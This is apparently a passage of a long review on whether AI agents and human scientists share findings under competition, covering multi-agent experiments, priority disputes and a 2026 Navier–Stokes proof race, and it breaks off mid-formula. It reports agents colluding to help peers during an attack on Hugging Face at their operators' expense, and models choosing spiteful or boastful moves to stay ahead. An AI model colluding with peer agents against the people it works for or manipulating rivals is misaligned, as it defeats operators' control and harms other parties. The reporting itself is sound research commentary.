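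The test that hid the scoreboard is the most relevant to leaderboards. The scoreboard showed each agent everyone's earnings, with its own entry marked, so it worked much like a ranking even though nobody had told the agents to compete. Hiding it raised the output of every model except Claude Sonnet 4, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's output barely rose. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, from a very low base. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparison with peers had made the weaker cooperators defensive, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had used the public figures to coordinate.

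Neither explanation is well supported. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell by 15%, but with five runs per condition the confidence intervals overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. The remedy also removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts. An agent that can't remember its plan to hold out for a better trade may share more for that reason alone. Testing the effect of a public ranking would require hiding the revenues and changing nothing else.

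Other work suggests that the effect of seeing peers' actions depends on the rewards. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes 1,080 runs of six games, each with ten identical agents, in which a manager decided which agents could see each other's past actions. Seeing more of these actions tended to help, or at least did no harm, in games where the agents' own interests broadly matched the group's. In a public-goods game, where each agent gains by leaving the contributions to others, the group did best with no such information. If this carries over to research contests, a public leaderboard would be more likely to do harm when rewards depend on rank than when they depend on the group's results.

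### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors. The closest recent results come from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), which examined whether models show concern for each other's welfare. It tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings, including some where helping had a real downside.

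In one setting, an agent has just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second agent arrives and can't run anything. The first agent can give up some of its places in the queue. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so, followed by GPT-5.5. The most and least generous models differed by 17 percentage points. In another setting, an agent working on a coding task sees messages from a peer that is struggling with a difficult proof. Agents usually continued their own work, and no model offered practical help in more than 29% of sessions, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

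An agent's friendliness was a poor predictor of its generosity. Claude Opus 4.8 comforted other agents more readily than it gave them resources, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. We could therefore infer little from an agent's encouraging posts on a platform's discussion board about what it would give up for its rivals.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated models from their own family better than other models, whereas Grok 4.3 treated other Groks worse. The difference, averaged across settings, was as much as 13 percentage points. Yadav and colleagues would not have detected this difference, because all the agents in each of their runs shared a model. On a platform like EinsteinArena, where agents with different owners meet, agents that favor their own family could form groups that share among themselves, even if no owner arranged it.

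These results don't show whether newer models would share findings in a contest. An agent still has a finding after sharing it, unlike computing time, and none of the four main settings ranked the agents against each other. Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less, so it may well share information more freely than computing time.

Outside the laboratory, some recent agents have helped each other far more than anyone wanted. Cassel and colleagues recount that in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents gave up some of their own task score to test techniques for the others' benefit. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and attributed their participation to a general inclination to help their peers. Nobody knows whether the agents cared about each other or treated the group as a single self. Either way, at least some current agents share what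 they learn even when their own reward gives them reason not to.

### Agents that know they are behind

A leaderboard constantly tells its competitors who is ahead. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked at how eight models respond to that knowledge. Each model chose one of four ways to divide points between itself and a peer:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer |
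|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

A model that maximizes only its own points takes option A, which is also best for the peer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took option B every time. They gave up one point and lowered the peer's score by five to finish two points ahead instead of two behind. A competitor that keeps a useful trick to itself makes a similar choice. Claude's stated reason was that B gave it "a modest advantage" that was reasonable in a competitive evaluation.

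After this first choice, Ramamoorthy and colleagues told the model that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and later showed it a move by the peer. The model could change its answer each time. Llama 4 Maverick became more aggressive when it was behind. In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C after its opponent made an aggressive move, giving up four of its own points to lower the opponent's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 didn't react.

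The labels Ramamoorthy and colleagues give the models deserve some caution. They describe Mistral Small as consistently cooperative because it justified its choices by fairness and mutual benefit, but it also chose option B, and the peer lost just as much. On one of the study's questionnaires, which were adapted from human psychology, models rated their envy between 4.7 and 6.7 out of 7 in response to statements such as "It eats me up inside when" another model does better. Statements worded this way are likely to draw dramatic answers, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues accept that the models may be describing feelings they don't have. In the points game, the peer's moves were assumed and the points couldn't be exchanged for anything. Nobody had any information to share, so the study measures a preference for being ahead, and we can only guess whether that preference makes agents withhold findings.

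Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, came closer to changing the reward itself. They compared ordinary debates between models with debates in which the prompt announced a zero-sum game with one winner and told the agents that losers would be removed from the platform. With four agents, a combined score for boasting, flattery, alarmist language and insults rose from 0.27 to 1.18 when the task was to write a persuasive essay. On factual questions, the score rose much less, from 0.07 to 0.19, while accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. Agents may have less to gain from boasting when somebody can check the answer, so competition may cause less of it in contests with a verifier.

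But every agent in these debates saw all the earlier proposals, so Ma and colleagues could not have observed agents withholding finished proposals. Their prompt also combined a rank reward with a threat of removal, so it is impossible to tell which of the two changed the agents' behaviour.

### A simulated race for scientific credit

The most realistic contest of this kind was built to produce training data. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a simulated research community of ten agents, all running on the model Kimi K3 but with different personalities and specialities. The agents choose from about 1,500 open problems and submit papers to an automated conference. The first accepted paper closes a problem, so any other agent working on it is scooped.

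The agents can work together through private messages, shared code and payments in a simulated currency. A paper worth *w* earns *w* if it has one author, and 2.2*w* to be shared if it has two or more. If two equally able agents race to solve the same problem, each can expect 0.5*w*. If they write the paper together and split the credit evenly, each gets 1.1*w*. An agent certain to win alone gains only 10% by taking on one co-author, and loses by taking on two, because each of the three then gets about 0.73*w*. The leader therefore has the least reason to share, as in the simpler models of two competitors.

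The game also rewards rank, because it ends when one agent reaches a target for credit, money or public attention. In a second version, the agents have a single team goal instead of competing, and they divide the work by expertise and share partial results early.

Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether competition makes agents withhold, because the report gives no figures for how often agents shared in either one. The versions also differ in more than the reward, since the cooperative team pools its submissions and works only on tasks that ask for improvements to existing methods. The K2 Team had recorded 380 runs by 20 August 2026, and those records could still be used to count how many partial results the agents passed on, and to whom.

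No published experiment appears to have varied the leaderboard reward itself and measured how much the agents shared, but *MACC* (2026) proposes a platform for doing so. In its contest, agents post their models, settings and intermediate results to a common board. Intermediate submissions can earn rewards, and when one agent reproduces another's result, both earn a reward. An experimenter could switch these rewards on and off while keeping the agents and problems the same.

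### Human habits, stated rewards or the wording of the prompt?

When an o3 agent treats its colleagues as trading partners, it may be reproducing habits of haggling and rivalry from human text, responding to the rewards it has read about, or reacting to a prompt whose wording makes the situation look like a market. Platform operators would like to know which, because they can change the rewards and the wording but usually not the model's training.

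Human text can't be the whole explanation. o3 and o3-mini come from the same company and were presumably trained on much of the same text, yet leverage came up constantly in one model's output and almost never in the other's. Something later in their training probably caused the difference.

There is decent evidence that models respond to stated rewards. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each received a score for how similar the other player was to itself. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor made no qualitative difference. But when cooperation gave the other player a larger benefit without increasing the cooperator's loss, models began to cooperate with less similar partners, as a player who weighs benefits against losses would.

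The wording of a prompt also affects agents' responses. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played two standard economic games, including one in which firms decide how much to produce. They tended to cooperate rather than settle into the competitive equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and described a situation in which one side could gain without the other losing. The models in neuralFOMO rejected hostile statements about a more successful peer more firmly when the questions described a workplace than when they described no setting.

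In their prompt, Yadav and colleagues tell each agent that it works for a company, show it a table of its colleagues' earnings in dollars, and give it tasks full of budgets and sales data. These details frame the game financially, although the researchers write that o3 used the language of trade without any such framing. An easy way to test whether the wording caused the haggling would be to rerun the game with the same payoffs and a different story, such as one about librarians who lend each other books.

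Yadav and colleagues tried only a $1,000 bonus, and testing other amounts could help explain why o3 responded to it. If o3 shared just as much for $1, it was probably taking the bonus as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. If its sharing rose steadily with the amount, it was more likely weighing the money. They could also place one o3 agent among nine programs that always answer requests, whatever they get in return. The agent would then gain nothing by withholding, so if it had been bargaining out of self-interest, it would have no reason to continue.

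Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed several tests of this kind in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. In their simulated environment, every agent must pay 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and the system shuts down any agent whose balance falls below zero. An agent chooses between packages of work that earn different amounts for itself and for another model. In one version, the other model never learns about the choice, so the agent cannot expect a favour in return. If the agent is equally generous whether or not the other model finds out, it probably wasn't motivated by the hope of a returned favour.

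Perrault and Wilder also suggest looking at agents whose rewards conflict with those of their own copies. An agent that values its group for its own sake should keep helping, whereas one that helps because copies usually share its goals should stop. Two copies of the same model competing for first place on a leaderboard are in roughly this situation. Applying their methods to current frontier models, Perrault and Wilder found that different models cooperate for different reasons, and that changing how the prompt frames the task or the agent's role can greatly alter a model's behaviour. A rule that makes one model share on one platform may therefore fail with another model, or with the same model under a different prompt.

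All of these tests change what a model reads, including any reward described in its prompt, whereas a reward during training changes the model itself. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent according to how much its message helps its teammates identify the right answer. For example, a message that raises a teammate's probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 gives that teammate one bit of information. An agent trained this way might keep sharing when no prompt mentions a reward, but it might also keep sharing in a contest where its owner would rather it withheld information.

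Training could just as easily teach agents to compete. The K2 Team trained its K2-Horizon models partly on records from its simulated research community, in which agents competed for credit. These records make up a tiny fraction of the training data, so any effect may be too small to notice. But the team has published its data and the intermediate versions of its models from every stage of training. Researchers could train two copies of the same intermediate version, one on the competitive records and one on the cooperative ones, and compare how they play a game in which agents lose nothing by sharing.

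## What makes human researchers share or withhold?

Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI agents share what they know, but sociologists and economists have studied the same choice among scientists for decades. Scientists compete for credit much as agents compete for places on a leaderboard. Funders and companies have also changed the rules for sharing several times, so researchers can compare what scientists did before and after each change.

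### Common ownership and credit for being first

In 1942, Merton described a norm of common ownership in science, which forbids scientists from keeping their findings secret. He later explained how scientists reconcile this norm with ambition. When they publish a finding, they give up ownership of it and keep only the recognition for finding it. That recognition goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists fight over priority.

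Scientific American describes this "priority rule" as a potent incentive for scientists to share their knowledge. But it rewards publishing, not talking. A biologist who describes half-finished work to a colleague at a conference gives a potential rival a head start and gets no claim to the result in return. Isaac Newton found a way around this in 1676, in a letter to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz that contained a central idea of calculus scrambled into an anagram. Newton could later unscramble it to prove having known the idea, but Leibniz could learn nothing from it. (They still ended up in a bitter dispute over who had invented calculus.)

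Scientists have good reason to worry about rivals. Merton collected 264 cases in which two or more people made the same discovery independently. In a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and a third were moderately or very concerned that it would happen to their current work.

### Refusals after publication and secrecy before it

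In a 2002 survey, Eric Campbell and colleagues questioned 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the hundred American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Among geneticists who had requested the data or materials behind another academic's published findings, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years (Harvard, 2002). Only 12% of geneticists said they had refused anyone.

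The two figures can be consistent, although some respondents probably remembered other people's refusals better than their own. About 10% of all requests ended in refusal. Someone who makes six requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has a 47% chance of being refused at least once.

The geneticists who admitted to withholding could give several reasons. The most common, given by 80%, was that producing the data or materials was too much work. To protect a chance to publish was also a common reason, with 64% citing a student's or junior colleague's and 53% citing their own. Competition matters, but a reward for sharing would also have to compensate for the time it takes. These scientists had already received credit for the findings, so they had little more to gain by helping, and the same data might support their next paper.

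How much researchers share before publication varies a great deal between fields. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields. In seven of those fields, most researchers disclosed results before publication. They did so to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators. Some, however, left crucial results out of their talks. Some also announced what they were working on to keep others away from their exact problem, a motive most common in fields that rely heavily on formulas, such as mathematics.

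Thursby and colleagues related about 70% of the variation between fields to researchers' beliefs about their field's norms, competition and commercial interests. Cause and effect are harder to separate, because competition may make scientists secretive, but seeing colleagues keep secrets may also make scientists think competition is fierce. Haeussler and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2014 when they tested their model of scientists exchanging materials (described earlier) on a survey of life scientists in Germany and Britain. Those who saw more competition were generally less willing to share, which fits the model but doesn't show that competition was the reason.

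### How much does coming second cost?

How much researchers fear being beaten to a discovery should depend on how much they would lose, and structural biology is a good field for measuring that. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, whose records can be used to identify teams that were working on the same structure at the same time. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) compared the teams that came first with the teams they beat. The beaten teams were less likely to publish in top journals, and their work received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft, Hill and Stein reported that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

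The losing paper can expect about 21% fewer citations than the winning one, but the scientists Hill and Stein surveyed predicted 59% fewer, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

This mistake can make scientists greatly overestimate what they lose by sharing. In the earlier example of agents A and B, A lost 0.075 of the prize by sharing its partial result. If the runner-up instead receives 79% as much as the winner when both succeed, A loses only about 0.016. But if A believes the runner-up receives only 41% as much, it expects to lose about 0.044, nearly three times the true amount. A scientist with the same belief might turn down an exchange that would leave both sides better off.

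Luck decides many close races, so comparing winners with losers gives fairly good evidence of what priority itself is worth. But the archive contains only teams that deposited a structure. A team that gave up halfway after hearing about a rival wouldn't appear, and may have lost everything it put in. The penalty for losing may also be larger in other fields, because a second team's structure can confirm or improve on the first, while a second proof of a theorem by the same method adds very little.

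### When funders and patent holders changed the rules

In February 1996, leaders of the public Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to release human DNA sequences much faster. Their laboratories would put every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters into a public database automatically, preferably within a day. American guidelines had previously let laboratories keep such data private for up to six months. The agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, had force because the organisations that funded the sequencing backed it.

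The laboratories did start releasing their data daily, so the case shows that a few powerful funders can get research teams to disclose results long before publication. It's less clear how much of the change the rule caused, because there was no second public project without the rule for comparison. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led two of the largest sequencing centres, had already released data quickly in their work on the roundworm genome, and argued for the same practice in Bermuda. The laboratories had also divided the human genome among themselves, so releasing data usually didn't help another laboratory finish the same stretch first.

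Daily release also put the data's producers at a disadvantage. Celera, a company that set out in 1998 to produce its own sequence of the human genome, could use the data that the public project was required to release while restricting access to its own. Academic outsiders could also analyse new sequences before the laboratories that produced them had time to. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and scientists kept rapid release but asked users to let the producers publish the first full analysis of their own data. They were in effect trying to restore some of the priority that early disclosure had put at risk.

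*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) has a comparison group, which the Bermuda case lacks. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice, and its terms made it difficult for academics to use the mice and share them. In 1998 and 1999, the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that relaxed those terms for academic research. Murray and colleagues compared later citations to papers that had introduced the affected mice with citations to papers about other engineered mice, which the agreements did not cover.

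Follow-up research on the affected mice increased relative to research on the others, and much of the increase came from work in new directions. Easier access therefore seems to have raised idea diversity, the number of different approaches a group pursues at one time. Any general growth in mouse research would have raised work on both groups of mice, so the difference between them is reasonably strong evidence that easier access caused the increase. The comparison would be misleading if interest in the affected mice was about to grow anyway, which could also have been why the NIH pressed for an agreement.

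However, the study examines what scientists do when they can get the mice. We can't conclude from it that anyone became more willing to help a rival, because a scientist who refused to send a mouse before 1998 may have been obeying a contract.

### A rumour and ten thousand agents

Announcing work on a problem deters rivals only if they expect to lose to whoever started first. On 8 September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that an announcement may now attract rivals instead. AI can solve so many problems in some areas of mathematics that finding a promising one has become the hard part. According to Tao, "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a huge AI effort that solves it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians might then stop telling each other about promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. In a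 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao also describes good open problems as a resource that people are now using up without replacing.

OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that same day. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether the speeds they describe can grow without limit in a finite time. An internal OpenAI model proved that they can, and the company published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

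OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had a much stronger model in training and set it to work on all the Millennium problems still open, as well as some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved its agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

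After most of a year of slow progress, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved a result about the Euler equations. The result was related to a Millennium problem but did not solve it, so the rumour that they had solved one was false. OpenAI spent millions of dollars, according to its executives, without knowing what the two had found.

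The rumour at least affected the timing of OpenAI's attempt, though the company might have tried soon anyway, because its researchers say the model's sudden improvement also prompted them. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

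Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard more than this. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions, and the pair had chosen the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and OpenAI's proof used it too. OpenAI says it gave all four versions to different groups of agents. Scientific American reports that the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, although Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said its model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way.

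The resemblance has an innocent explanation. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their work was public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Their case also shows that researchers can earn credit for a direction after someone else reaches the result. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

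Information might also have travelled through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, into which Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts. OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it conceded that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company gave the *New York Times* a more strongly worded statement the following evening. Whatever happened in this case, mathematicians who can't be sure that their drafts will stay private may have to choose between secrecy and the best available tools.

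The rumour also made Buckmaster and Alpöge publish sooner. A computer had verified their Euler proof by 22 August. They would have preferred to spend weeks making it readable, but they released a rough version on 7 September. The models in which researchers get credit for each stage predict this earlier publication when a rival may be close behind.

Unlike a result, a research direction earns no credit by itself. Suppose a mathematician mentions a promising direction and gets advice that doubles their speed, but one rival hears about the direction and starts pursuing it too. If the rival works at the mathematician's original speed, the mathematician has a 2/3 chance of finishing first. If the rival works at ten times that speed, the chance falls to 1/6. Faster rivals therefore make it riskier to mention a direction, though they also make it more urgent to publish results.

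### Have mathematicians become more secretive?

A mathematician who keeps new directions secret can't do anything about the ones already in print. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, points out that lists of open problems, which mathematicians compile to guide students and colleagues, now also serve as lists of targets for AI. (The title alludes to a science-fiction idea that civilisations stay silent because anyone who hears them might attack.)

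Anderson tested this on a public list of problems in algebraic combinatorics. Anderson gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra three of the problems, with prompts that contained no mathematical content beyond the problem itself. The models struggled with one problem and, in a couple of hours, produced papers claiming to solve the other two. Anderson had not checked the solutions closely or verified them in Lean, but might have told a journal editor that the papers were worth sending to a referee.

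The test also shows that someone worried about exposure can still choose openness. Anderson published the papers and the transcripts, "warty prompts and all", partly to persuade sceptics of what the models can do. Anderson had put hardly any work into the solutions, so had little to lose. The choice would be harder for someone who had spent a year on them.

How bad it is for AI to "flatten" a problem depends partly on what a mathematician wants from the problem. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is a means to understanding and that mass-producing answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, describes it as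 a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but says that mathematicians differ in what they value. Some want understanding mainly to help them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. This difference bears on sharing, though that is not Gowers's subject. Someone who simply wants the answer might welcome ten thousand agents working on a problem, but someone who hopes to learn from the search has a reason to keep quiet about it, even if nobody will dispute the credit.

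In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen predicts that the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. He argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that groups of mathematicians can interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with very long human proofs. If so, mathematicians would depend even more on companies publishing their results in a form that others can study.

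There is no good evidence yet that mathematicians share fewer research directions than they did before. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about it since September, and a direction that someone keeps secret leaves no record. Most of the available evidence is testimony. In posts collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt von Hippel describes the fear that someone could hear about a problem, "decide to tackle it on a whim", and get so far ahead that the original researcher could never catch up.

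An anonymous early-career mathematician, writing in the same collection, has a different reason for holding work back that doesn't involve hiding it from rivals. This person solved so many open problems with GPT Pro in a month that publishing everything would mean ten papers in one semester. The mathematician thinks that would clearly be wrong, partly because it would burden referees, but a university may count those papers when deciding on tenure.

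Mathematicians' organisations have so far responded with advice. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, came out in June, before the Navier–Stokes dispute. Its recommendations to researchers, listed in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, include disclosing the tools they use, following the principles of open science and taking care over attribution. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and proposed changes to how departments review research and hire people. These changes could make sharing more worthwhile by changing what earns credit, but it's too early to know whether departments will adopt them.

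### What AI companies disclose

In his post warning about rumours, Tao also criticised AI companies for refusing to disclose their negative results or how they reach their solutions. Without that information, mathematicians can't tell which problems are hard for AI, or therefore which directions are safe to discuss. OpenAI's announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof partly addresses this criticism.

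| Information | What OpenAI disclosed in its announcement |
|---|---|
| The result | The full proof and a Lean version |
| The scale of the search | Numbers of agents, messages and tokens, and the time taken |
| The prompts | A general description; OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them |
| The other Millennium problems | That it had tried them and then moved the agents to Navier–Stokes |
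| The model | That it was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training |

The announcement also describes how OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. But it contains almost nothing about what failed, so a mathematician working on another Millennium problem can't learn from it which approaches the agents tried or where they got stuck.

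A company can also disclose a great deal in a form that is hard to use. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on mathematics and theoretical physics. In another Planet Musings post, the physicist Matt Strassler found a few of the results important but complained that most of the papers were long and extremely difficult to read, and that there weren't enough experts to check them all. Some mathematicians would rather companies stayed away from such problems until outsiders can use the same models. At the end of September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted recommendations that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

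These disclosures mostly concern a model's capabilities rather than how it might fail or cause harm. A rival could learn from the Navier–Stokes proof roughly how strong OpenAI's new model was, but not how to build one. A company therefore gives away fairly little by sharing a proof, and gets good advertising. Sharing can still threaten the company's lead, because news of a rival's success can be enough to start a race, as Altman's remark about Anthropic shows.

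The same rivals have sometimes chosen to share safety findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used its own internal tests to check the other's public models for signs of misalignment, and both published the results. These included weaknesses in both companies' models but no instructions for training a stronger one. This fits the argument that competitors lose little by sharing findings that don't change who wins, although one exchange about models already on the market is limited evidence.

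The Navier–Stokes announcement has only one sentence on safeguards, stating that OpenAI applied the same monitoring and isolation as in all its evaluations of frontier models. Other companies planning to run 10,000 agents at once would probably want to know how that monitoring worked and whether it caught anything.

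## Does more sharing lead the group to better results?

Sharing can make a group worse even when it makes every agent better, because it can reduce the diversity of ideas. The argument so far has mostly assumed that sharing helps the group. In the example of agents A and B, A's partial result raised the chance that someone solved the problem from 0.60 to 0.75, but the higher figure depends on B continuing to work independently. If B instead follows A's approach so closely that the two succeed or fail together, each still has a 0.50 chance of success, but the group's chance is also 0.50, lower than the 0.60 it would have had if A had shared nothing.

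### Teams against agents working alone

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents that could communicate with the same number of agents working alone. The communicating agents were identical and had no leader. They logged their findings and failures and posted their measured results in a shared directory.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A group solves a game if any member clears every level. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely solves these games alone. (Newer models solve them easily, which would leave teams little room to improve.)

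Three communicating agents solved 4.6% of games on average, against 1.4% for three independent agents. Five communicating agents solved 8.0%, against 2.2% for five independent ones. Matching the team of three would take 13 independent agents, and matching the team of five would take 33. Park and colleagues summarise this as a team of *k* agents matching 4*k* independent ones, which understates their result for five.

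Most of the gain came from a few games. The teams of five solved only four of the 25 games even once. On one of those four, a single agent failed all 64 attempts, while the team succeeded in 65% of its attempts. Communication raised the furthest level reached on 18 games and lowered it slightly on seven.

Teams also did better on tasks closer to research, such as writing a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 on this task, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and 0.894 for the previous record. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible. Its own version was slow and barely changed the score for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description and made it fast enough to use, and a third extended it to the walls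 of the rectangle. The first agent would have received little credit on a leaderboard, but both later improvements depended on its idea.

On another task, a team of four agents shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working independently reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human version was 2,461 bytes.

These comparisons test communication combined with rules for choosing approaches. The team's instructions required each agent to choose an approach that nobody else had claimed, to adopt a rival approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then to keep some variation of its own. A shared directory without these rules might have helped less.

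*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested a slower form of sharing in an earlier experiment. Automated laboratories, each made up of several agents, posted papers to a server and could search for each other's. They looked for ways of prompting a small model to solve more problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. One laboratory that could read its own earlier papers raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three laboratories sharing their papers reached about 79.8%, and progressed faster but used more computing. The difference in accuracy is only about eight questions, and three laboratories have more chances than one to find a good prompt even if they share nothing.

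In both experiments, the researchers had set the agents up to share. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that started sharing only partway through a project to improve a language model by further training. For almost 16 hours, they read each other's files but wrote no notes for their teammates. The operator then told them something their instructions hadn't mentioned, that the final result would count the team's submission. From then on they shared without further prompting. One agent worked out why the models kept falling into repetitive loops, and all four were using its fix within six hours of its first use. The best score rose from 49.7 to 57.3 over roughly the same period. This is a single run, and the agent might have found the fix anyway, but the sudden change in note-writing is what we would expect if the agents were responding to a group reward.

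### When independent agents do better

Agents use part of their budget to read and write messages. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, independent agents were ahead of those that shared until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). On two of the games, Park and colleagues split one agent's normal number of moves among a team of five, and the team did worse than a single agent with all the moves. Each agent needs enough resources to find something worth sharing.

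The benefit also depends on whether a task has intermediate steps that agents can check. Suppose agent X needs 2 hours for the first stage of a project and 8 for the second, while Y needs 7 and 3. Working alone, each takes 10 hours. If they share each stage as soon as one of them finishes it, the project takes 2 + 3 = 5 hours. In general, if *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* needs for stage *j*, the two completion times are

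T(alone) = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ and T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

Without sharing, one agent has to be quick at every stage. With sharing, a different agent can be quick at each.

Park and colleagues also use this model to show how copying can cancel the benefit of sharing. Suppose each of ten stages takes an agent one hour on average, with random times as in the race models. Five agents that share their progress finish in 2 hours on average, while the fastest of five working alone takes about 6.6 hours. But if sharing leads all five to run the same search at every stage, they take 10 hours, the same as one agent. If they run two different searches between them, they take 5 hours, which is still faster than the independent agents.

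When a task has only one stage, the two formulas give the same time, so sharing gains nothing. This may explain the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The official check runs only after the agents finish, and the feedback they can get earlier is often incomplete. A single agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, two communicating agents solved 60.7%, and two independent agents solved 62.4%. The difference between the two pairs could be chance. The independent pair also had an advantage because each agent submitted its own answer to the official check, while the communicating pair had to agree on one.

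### Larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. When these agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The forum group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about three.

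Much of this gap arose because Anthropic confined the separate agents to core directories, while about half of the group's finds lay outside them. Within those directories, the group and the separate agents used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They also found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. The agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which probably helped. To measure how much, Anthropic would have to let the separate agents search anywhere too.

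A group can also grow too large. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents: all working alone, all in one team with a forum, or in ten teams of ten with no contact between teams. A verifier then picked the best solution. The tasks ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks where the researchers tested it. On two of those four, the large team scored below the best of the 100 separate agents.

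They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts has an expected score of

μ + σ*a*ₙ,

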